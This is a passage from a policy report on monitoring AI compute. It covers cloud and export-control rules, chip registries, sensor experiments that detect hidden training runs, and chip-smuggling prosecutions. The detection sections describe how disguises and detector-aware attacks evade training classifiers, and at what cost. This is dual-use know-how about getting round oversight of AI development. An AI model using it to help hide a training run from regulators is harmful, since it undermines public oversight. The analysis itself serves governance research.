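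Members of Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which came before the House on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) had argued for the Senate version because the bureau "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. The bill would give the bureau that authority and let it decide the details, including which chips and countries to cover. The House passed the bill, which was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility*, 2026). The think tank IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

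Without waiting for the Senate, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule avoids the question of authority by licensing the chips instead of remote access to them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

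"Significant" has a number attached. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), counted at one data centre or across several that share work as a unified whole. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For a chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers:

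1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

With chips two and a half times as fast, 300 would be enough. The limit is far lower than anything in the state laws on frontier models, but it applies to speed, not total computation. At 40% use, 750 chips would need almost 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a renter with exactly that many chips would still be within the limit.

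| Measure | Who reports or applies, and to whom | Size that triggers it | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Cloud companies check foreign customers and report their training runs to Commerce | None for identity checks; undecided for training | Civil: $250,000 or twice the transaction. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years | Not final by March 2025; no sign of revival |
| January 2026 House draft | Cloud companies inform intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | None | None stated | Draft bill |
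| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies may inform Commerce | Suspicion, not size | None for silence, since reporting is voluntary | Proposed June 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce could require licences | Left to Commerce | Existing export-control penalties | Passed the House; before the Senate in July 2026 |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Exporters and overseas data centres apply to Commerce for licences | 12,000,000 TPP | Existing export-control penalties | In force |

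### Whether any rule reaches a domestic customer

None of these measures requires a seller or cloud company to report a customer in the United States that buys or rents computing power for its own use. The 2024 proposal comes closest, since a cloud company would have to ask every new customer for enough information to determine whether they are a US person. The rest of the rule would not apply to customers who are. The definition covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and "any person located in the United States", so it would include a foreign hacker living in Chicago.

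The November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The federal government will therefore receive records of chips that American companies install in these countries, but not of those they install in the United States.

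The rule also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that a working group of specialists thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to chips shipped overseas, but legally harder to regulate foreign customers' use of machines inside the United States. If so, whether to restrict a Chinese company from renting computing power at a data centre in Virginia is still up to the Senate.

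In Europe, the duty to notify the Commission applies to both European and foreign developers. But developers have to report themselves, and the AI Act doesn't require chip sellers or cloud companies to report their customers. California and New York follow the same pattern.

### What a cloud company could do

A domestic rule would probably have to rely on cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for them. As a securer, a cloud company protects its buildings and its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it collects information on customers and their use of chips and gives it to the authorities when the law requires. As a verifier, it checks whether a developer's statements to a regulator are true. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off service to a customer who breaks the rules.

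The 2024 proposal mostly involves record-keeping, with some enforcement. Cloud companies may be most useful to a regulator like the EU's AI Office as verifiers, since the office currently relies on developers' own figures. If a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, its cloud company could check that figure against what it billed the developer.

A bill is surprisingly informative about size. Suppose it shows 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, rented for 100 days. Even if the chips never paused, they could not have done more than this:

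1,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

At a more realistic 40% use, the total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company can therefore tell, without looking at any code or data, that this customer did not reach 10^25 FLOP on the company's machines alone, though it cannot tell what the customer did elsewhere.

Billing data is a poorer guide to the type of job. A customer who reserves a single block of chips with fast links between them and keeps them constantly busy for two months could well be training a model. A service that answers users' questions tends to have busier and quieter hours, which show up on the bill if the company buys computing power by the minute. But other heavy jobs can look much like training on an invoice. Billing records are therefore good enough for deciding which customers to ask about, but far too weak to prove a violation.

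### A register of chips

Customer checks cover only rented chips. To cover chips that people own, Sastry and colleagues suggest a registry with a unique identifier on each chip, the same kind of registry that Shavit's inspections depend on.

Reporting duties would cover each chip from its first sale to its destruction. At the first sale, the seller would record the chip's identifier, the buyer's verified name and the place where the buyer will install it. At resale, the old owner would report the new one and remain responsible for the chip until the record was updated. At the end of the chip's life, the owner would have to prove that it had been destroyed, because otherwise owners could claim that any chip an inspector couldn't find had been scrapped.

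Small errors would add up quickly. If owners failed to record transfers of 5% of chips each year, only 81% of chips (0.95^4) would have a complete history after four years, and nearly a fifth of the entries could name the wrong owner. Such errors matter more now that the first big wave of AI chips is reaching the second-hand market. Tang and Tran mention that American data centres are already decommissioning Nvidia H200s, which remain well suited to large-scale training.

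No American rule creates such a registry for domestic sales. The Chip Security Act, a bill on checking the location of exported chips, would not create one either. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department is therefore unlikely to propose a domestic chip registry.

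### One buyer and one renter

A company that buys 500 chips for its own building would pay $15 million at $30,000 per chip. At 40% use, the chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a sixth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and would need 19 months to reach it. A developer that rents 1,000 chips from each of three cloud companies for 100 days could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP with each company's chips, and just over 10^25 FLOP in total.

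| Rule or proposal | Company that buys 500 chips | Developer that rents from three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Not covered, because it rents nothing | American: each cloud company confirms this and stops. Foreign: three identity files, with training reports only if Commerce sets a low enough size |
| January 2026 House draft | Not covered | Foreign only, and agencies hear of it only if it has links to a specified foreign entity |
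| November 2026 remote-access rule | Not covered in the United States. In Malaysia the seller needs a licence, unless the buyer has US headquarters | Covered if its headquarters are in China, for example, and the data centres are abroad: 1,000 chips make 16,000,000 TPP |
| EU AI Act | No duty to declare chips | Must notify the Commission itself if it offers the model in the EU |
| Chip registry | Recorded at sale | Lists the three cloud companies as owners and says nothing about the renter |
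| Customer checks at home, with pooled totals | Not covered | Found, if the three companies recognise it as one customer |

The government would learn of an American buyer in the United States only through a registry, and none exists. Biden's order would not have helped, because its reporting requirement for computing clusters began at the equivalent of 100,000 of these chips. His administration's worldwide licensing scheme for chip exports, which the government never enforced and formally rescinded in November, also gave small buyers abroad a large allowance. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts it at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, enough for about 1,680 of the chips.

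The renter is a different problem because the three cloud companies together have all the information needed to find it. If the developer is American, no American rule requires any of them to report it, and even under the 2024 proposal a foreign developer would appear as three separate customers. A government that wanted to know about both the renter and the buyer would need two systems, pooled customer checks for the renter and a registry for the buyer.

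### Objections and replies

Companies object most readily to the cost. According to DWT, the Commerce Department answered in 2024 that many cloud companies already take most of these steps, and it asked for figures on the rest. That answer is reasonable for large customers. The developer in the example would pay about $14 million, so even an identity check costing a few thousand dollars would hardly matter. But the answer is weak for someone spending $20, whom the 2024 proposal treats in much the same way. Applying the checks only above a minimum size would remove most of the expense and still cover anyone capable of a large training run.

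Privacy is a harder objection to answer because catching split jobs requires a lower threshold. Members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if a developer could split a job among about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the size of the run that policymakers care about. A tenth of the EU threshold is 10^24 FLOP, which 290 chips can reach in 100 days. Cloud companies would also have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across accounts. Tang and Tran point out that the burden would fall mostly on lawful users such as academics and start-ups.

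Other members of the group replied that any sensible threshold would cover only expensive clusters, because ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less computing power than frontier training. This argument is persuasive for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and still fairly persuasive at 10^25. It fails if the limit must also cover small actors, because a threshold low enough to include a group with a hundred chips would also include many university laboratories, and monitoring would no longer be narrow as promised. Domestic customers might also object on constitutional grounds to the collection of their records.

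Demand could also shift to foreign cloud companies, or to the overseas sites of American ones, if countries define remote access differently, according to Tang and Tran. The November rule partly addresses this because its licence requirement also applies to later re-exports and changes of use, and to American chips inside foreign-made machines. This makes it difficult for a company headquartered in China to avoid the rule by using a cloud company in a third country. The rule doesn't cover an American developer who rents from a cloud company abroad, since it applies only to customers from embargoed countries and Macau.

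Tang and Tran expect that if renting becomes harder while some chips remain on sale, restricted firms will buy hardware instead, which could increase smuggling. The United States loosened its chip sales rules in January 2026, when it began considering licences for China case by case for chips rated below 21,000 TPP. The law firm Pillsbury says this class includes the H200 and its AMD rival. Five hundred of these chips total less than 10,500,000 TPP, which is within the remote-access limit. The licences require the seller to disclose likely remote users, but Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit this once the chips are in China.

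The usual answer to the problem of second-hand sales is a registry that would hold the last recorded owner responsible. This should work for a cloud company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it works much less well for a bankrupt start-up whose creditors sell its servers at auction.

### Banks and explosives

Governments already impose similar reporting duties in other fields, where they also cover domestic customers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and suspicious transactions at lower amounts, to the Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN. Bank customers who split up cash transactions to avoid these reports commit a crime called structuring. The 2024 cloud proposal has no equally strong rule against evading reports on training runs. Its definition of a transaction mentions arrangements designed to evade the rules, but only the rules that bar particular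 foreign customers or countries.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that investigators followed up a median of only 4% of suspicious-activity reports. The true rate of use is probably higher, because banks have an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. Still, the finding is a reason to avoid reporting large numbers of harmless customers. A compute rule with a high threshold would produce far fewer reports, because few customers can spend millions of dollars on chips.

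The political mood is also unhelpful. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of cross-border payments and to extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The same month, it proposed changing how often banks must collect details of who owns their business customers (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). The 2024 cloud proposal modeled its ownership checks on these bank checks.

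The EU's law on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can use to make bombs, may be a better guide for small actors. Regulation 2019/1148 bars the general public from buying the most dangerous ones above set concentrations, unless a country chooses to license buyers. It also requires sellers to report suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts within 24 hours. Even a small purchase can be suspicious, depending on the circumstances, for example if the customer cannot explain what the chemical is for. It is hard to measure how many attacks the law prevents, because attacks that never happen leave no record.

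A duty like this could catch a buyer of 500 chips, whose order falls below every size threshold. A chip dealer would notice an order from a company with no data centre, no staff and no clear use for the chips, and would have to report it. But the dealer would have no reason to report a group with a plausible business plan and a lease on a warehouse.

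## Experiments: telling training apart from other work

Seferis and Fist's method for adding up a job split among cloud companies works only if each company knows which of its jobs are training, and billing records are too coarse to show this. During 2026, several researchers tested whether sensors could identify training without anyone looking at a customer's code or data. Their detectors are very accurate when nobody tries to evade them, and most ways of evading them are expensive. False alarms are the harder problem, because almost all the jobs a regulator would monitor are presumably legitimate.

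### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model at once. Each chip runs its share of the data through the model (the forward pass), then works back through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass). The chips then exchange their results, update the weights and start again. None of them can begin the next cycle until the slowest has finished, so their power draw rises and falls together, about once a second.

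*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle for engineers concerned with grid stability. In the model, computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. Real swings may be much larger. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of a large cluster of modern chips can fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second.

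Power use rises and falls irregularly during inference, unlike in training. A chatbot's servers, for example, handle many requests together, and requests join and leave the group at every step.

Training also takes more energy for the same amount of text. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a page takes about three times as much computation as processing it with a finished model. Programmers can't remove this difference, but it is of limited use to an inspector because a power meter doesn't show how much text the chips processed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the reading was consistent with hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so it ruled out practically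 nothing. That figure fell to about 6% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work.

A single snapshot of a chip's arithmetic also can't reliably distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked at how many operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 set-ups that were not training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore have to look at how the signals change over time.

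### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari built their detector on nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. These cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out. Taking the readings once a second does not measurably slow the chip, and none of them reveals the model's weights or the training data.

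Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each window in 166 numbers, such as averages, trends and the strength of any repeating pattern. They then sorted the windows with a "random forest", which combines the results of many decision trees (400 here). Each tree sorts a window through a series of yes-or-no questions about its numbers.

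The classifier correctly sorted 98.2% of windows from runs that were not among its examples. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the examples and tested on that model, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. This result is encouraging for regulators, who will rarely have samples from every new chip.

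In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds alternately designing deliberate disguises and improving the classifier. New disguises often worked well at first, and one escaped detection completely, but the classifier caught every case of a disguise once it had examples. Because a regulator will also meet unfamiliar disguises, they then trained the classifier without each of 20 families of disguise in turn and tested it on the missing family. It caught at least 90% of windows in 15 of the families. For two families designed with full access to the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier, detection averaged 43% and 87%, which gives a regulator good reason to keep its detector secret.

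The 43% figure probably makes hiding look easier than it would be over a long run. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so if errors were spread evenly, a disguised job would set off about 1,240 alarms a day and an innocent one about 90, making them easy to tell apart. But some innocent jobs may well set off the alarm constantly, and some disguises may consistently avoid it. The recordings averaged only a few minutes each, which is too short to show how often either would happen.

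Jobs that used several chips were easier to detect because traffic between chips provides further clues. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised ones. This result matters more than the weaker single-chip results because anyone training near a legal threshold needs thousands of chips. However, the experiments used at most eight chips, all in one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive, which is plausible but untested.

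The main weakness of the chip's own readings is that software reports them. When a customer rents a chip, the cloud company controls that software. But a chip's owner controls all of the software and could report false figures, however good the classifier is.

### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can avoid relying on the owner's software by measuring the electricity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier, also a random forest, separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

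The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights, because it spends most of that step moving data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about 10 million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. A classifier given examples of three disguises and tested on the fourth caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during a weight update raised the lowest figure from 48% to 98%.

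Hiding the training reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326. That is a long delay for a company racing its competitors, but a patient developer might accept it, since even the slowest of these runs would finish within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist assume a developer will wait.

Kimpson used the same kind of probe to record the work that an operator had declared, then had a program flag anything else, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needed no examples of hidden training, which is an advantage when the next disguise is unknown.

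Those 8.8 hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many at scale, because 3,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 8,200 a day. Kimpson also used a single chip and a small model of 168 million parameters.

An alarm from this monitor means that the work is undeclared, and that work may or may not be training. When Kimpson ran ordinary, undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The method therefore suits an agreement that requires an operator to declare everything it runs, but it is of little use to a cloud company whose customers may run whatever they like.

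The monitor's accuracy also depends on the recordings of declared work that it uses as a reference. With a reference taken from a short stretch of one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When Kimpson left one type of declared work out of part of the reference, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He recommends that inspectors witness the recording and test the monitor with work they know to be training.

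Kimpson also tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading, an ordinary part of running a chatbot, as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but missed one hidden training run entirely. His equipment and workloads differed from theirs, so this was not a fair test of the classifiers. But a regulator that bought a ready-made detector would face similar differences, and the 97% figure doesn't guarantee how well the detector would perform under those conditions.

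### One meter for the whole building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues propose putting a single meter on a datacentre's electricity supply, which would be less work than clamping a probe to each of 3,000 chips. They simulated all of their power recordings. They generated the training signal with Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements. They wrote the inference model themselves and did not check it against real recordings.

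Training is hard to detect at the level of a building because its rhythm drifts. A single slow chip delays the whole cluster, and heat or a congested network can change the pace for seconds to hours. A test that looks for a fixed rhythm soon loses the signal. In the simulations, one such test caught 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

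Kimpson and colleagues solve this with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They split five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, they measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. They then map the results with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. A training run appears as a bright trail that wanders up and down, while inference appears as scattered specks.

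The tracker then looks for the best path across the map, choosing one rhythm in each frame. A path gains points for brightness and loses points whenever it jumps to a different rhythm:

score = (total brightness − total size of jumps) ÷ number of frames

Brightness is the natural logarithm of a rhythm's strength relative to the typical strength in that frame. Moving one place up or down the map subtracts one point, which a path can recover by reaching a spot about 2.7 times as strong. The tracker can therefore follow a bright trail that bends, but gains little by jumping between random specks. In one simulated example of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

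With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, the tracker caught at least 96% of runs that operators were not trying to hide. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The requirement is modest, but the one-second readings that grid operators routinely collect do not meet it.

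Of eight kinds of disguise, only one hid a large share of windows from the tracker. Its most effective version hid training in 73% of them. A real run lasts for weeks, though, and a regulator can add up weak evidence. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and turn it into a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (2√p)

An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.71, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives 5. The test multiplies these together and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, an innocent building's multiplier averages at most 1, so the chance that its product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the regulator watches. Five windows in a row at p = 0.01 are enough to raise the alarm, since 5^5 is 3,125.

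This day-long test caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the runs it missed, the product had no tendency to grow, so running the same test for longer would not help.

Hiding in this way did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same computation. In tests on a small language model, the most effective version of the disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another version needed 267% more, and the day-long test always caught it within six hours. If the same ratios held for a run of 10^25 FLOP that would normally cost $14 million, hiding it would raise the cost to between $27 million and $51 million. The ratios may not hold at that scale, because the test model had only 30 million parameters.

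### Signs from real power lines

There is some evidence that the rhythm can be measured from outside the building. Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, recorded an AI site for more than a year with fast grid sensors. The site's power rose and fell about every two and a half seconds, and the swings at first looked like grid instability, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Jones and Vanfretti, 2026) presents two months of data from an AI training site whose rhythms changed over time, which is why a tracker has to follow them. In May 2026, the US grid-reliability body, NERC, issued an alert that named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to set off oscillations in the grid, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

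None of this gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for a real building. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave on the grid and found that almost all the simulation work on such swings used synthetic loads or loads inferred from computer activity. The tracker has the same weakness.

Grid companies may also make the signal fainter for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Southern Company limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies that include the training rhythm. If each chip draws 850 watts and its power drops by 30% in each cycle, a cluster would reach that limit at very roughly 39,000 chips. Larger sites would have to smooth their demand, so a regulator might need to put its meter closer to the chips. A run of 3,000 chips would be well within the limit.

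A run spread over several sites would have a different signature. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, compare the one-second readings that grid operators already collect from different substations. They calculate what share of all the variation follows a single common pattern. If N substations vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, that share is:

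(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

Three unrelated substations give a value of one third, and three that move exactly together give 1. The method also shows which substations are involved. Chaudhary and colleagues designed it to help grid operators plan their reserves, and tested it only on a grid simulator with three data centres. It would at best suggest to a regulator which sites to ask about.

### How many alarms would be right

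Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the windows their classifier flagged really were training. A regulator could not expect anything like that, because more than half of their test material was training. The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common hidden training is:

share right = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of monitored workloads that are hidden training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Nobody knows r, but suppose it is one in 1,000. If a regulator monitors 100,000 workloads, then 100 of them are hidden training.

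| | Chip readings, one 30-second window | Building meter, day-long test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden training caught | 99 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Innocent workloads flagged | 3,057 | 100 |
| Alarms that are right | 3% | 47% |
| Alarms that are right if r is 1 in 100 | 25% | 90% |
| Alarms that are right if r is 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 8% |

The building meter does better even though it misses more hidden training, because its false-alarm rate is about 30 times lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chip classifier, whose figures come from a single half-minute window on real hardware, while the meter's come from a whole simulated day. A chip classifier that combined a day of readings would presumably do much better than 3%.

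The 47% may also be too high. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% instead of the intended 0.1%. At that rate, 37% of alarms would be correct. Innocent work with a regular rhythm is a bigger problem. Kimpson and colleagues found that a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a chip's own power controller could all pass for training. If one innocent building in 100 had such a load and the test flagged all of them, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. Keeping a list of each building's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, would remove some of these false alarms.

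Using both sensors should help. If a regulator checked chip readings only at buildings where the meter had raised an alarm, and the two sensors made unrelated errors, about 97% of the workloads flagged by both would be hidden training. But their errors are probably related, since a program that pulses like training on the meter may well do the same on the chip. Still, some disguises show up better on one sensor than the other. In Rahman and Tajdari's desktop tests, a wall-socket meter read 68 to 80 watts higher than the chip's sensor during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 watts higher under some disguises.

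Even a correct alarm shows only that someone is training a model, and most training is legal. To tell whether a run has crossed a threshold, the regulator still has to know how many chips it used and for how long. Ansari warns that training may also become harder to distinguish from inference as the two converge technically.

### Who installs and protects the sensors

| Sensor | Who installs it | Protection it needs |
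|---|---|---|
| Readings from rented chips | Nobody: the cloud company can collect them already | The customer must not control the underlying software |
| Readings from privately owned chips | The chipmaker, by adding security features | Tamper-proof readings, signed transmission, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring software |
| Current probe | An inspector, at each monitored chip | Physical access, tamper-proofing and probably a continuous presence on site |
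| Building meter | The regulator, on the supply cable | Tamper-evident seals and ownership by the regulator |

Cloud companies could start first, since they would not need new hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of chips with untrusted owners. Its method measures how long set tasks take and how the chip's memory behaves. This requires no security hardware, but it does not provide cryptographic guarantees.

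For privately owned chips, the building meter looks most practical because it requires one device per site and no cooperation from the chipmaker. It is less suited to small runs. In most of the simulations, the target run used 90% of the AI power behind the meter. A run on 100 chips in a building with 10,000 would use about 1%, far less than any share Kimpson and colleagues tested.

These sensors help only at sites that an authority already knows about. If a group keeps its hundred chips in an unknown warehouse, the authority would first have to find it by other means.

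## Enforcement records and simulations: following chips after sale

One way to find an unknown warehouse is to follow the chips that go into it. The US government has been trying to track chips since 2022, when it first restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Its export controls are the best real test so far of whether a state can keep track of AI chips after sale, because they are backed by licences, prison sentences and sellers' records. Investigators have broken up some large smuggling rings, but in the biggest known case they brought charges only after thousands of chips had probably been smuggled out.

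### The prosecutions

That case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men over servers built by Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they conspired to send servers assembled in the United States to China in breach of export law. Authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang remained a fugitive. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that prosecutors had not accused the company itself.

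The indictment describes about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $30,000 per chip, $510 million would buy 17,000 chips, which could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days if they were the kind used in the earlier calculations. The true number of chips is lower, because the price of a server covers more than its chips. Prosecutors describe several Chinese buyers, so there is no reason to think anyone used all the chips for one training run.

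In October Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

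On 8 December prosecutors announced new charges in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that these add to the Super Micro allegations. One defendant is Shuwei Shao, head of a Chinese electronics company. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that he worked with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

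The other cases are smaller. In Florida, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. All four lived in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In December 2025, the department announced a Texas case involving at least $160 million of chips, in which a company and its owner pleaded guilty.

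About a week after the first Super Micro indictment, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The three allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a hardware company in California and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

### What exposed the schemes

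Prosecutors seldom disclose what first led them to a smuggler. Accounts of the Super Micro case focus on surveillance footage, which may be powerful evidence in court but doesn't explain why investigators first became interested. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that the Bureau of Industry and Security generally relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies that report themselves, and visits to buyers overseas.

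Sellers are in the best position to stop a sale before it happens. Nvidia told the trade magazine CRN that Zheng, Kelly and English failed its customer checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That is a success for customer checks, but a narrow one, because a buyer Nvidia turns away can try a distributor or a reseller. Feldgoise points out that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

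In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). If the company that designs the chips could be so wrong about where they go, a regulator should not expect the company's sales records to show where they end up.

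Inspections abroad have helped in at least one case. According to a criminal complaint that prosecutors in California filed in August 2025, an American export officer in Singapore could not confirm that a shipment had arrived, and the customer named on the invoice did not exist at the address given. A missing company is easy to recognise, but in the Super Micro case prosecutors allege a deliberate effort to deceive inspectors. Grunewald's estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would be enough assumes that inspectors can trust what they count. To guard against deception, they may have to check each chip's identity electronically, which takes longer than counting racks.

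Trade data can reveal diversion that no one has reported. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with company records and trade data from Southeast Asia. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

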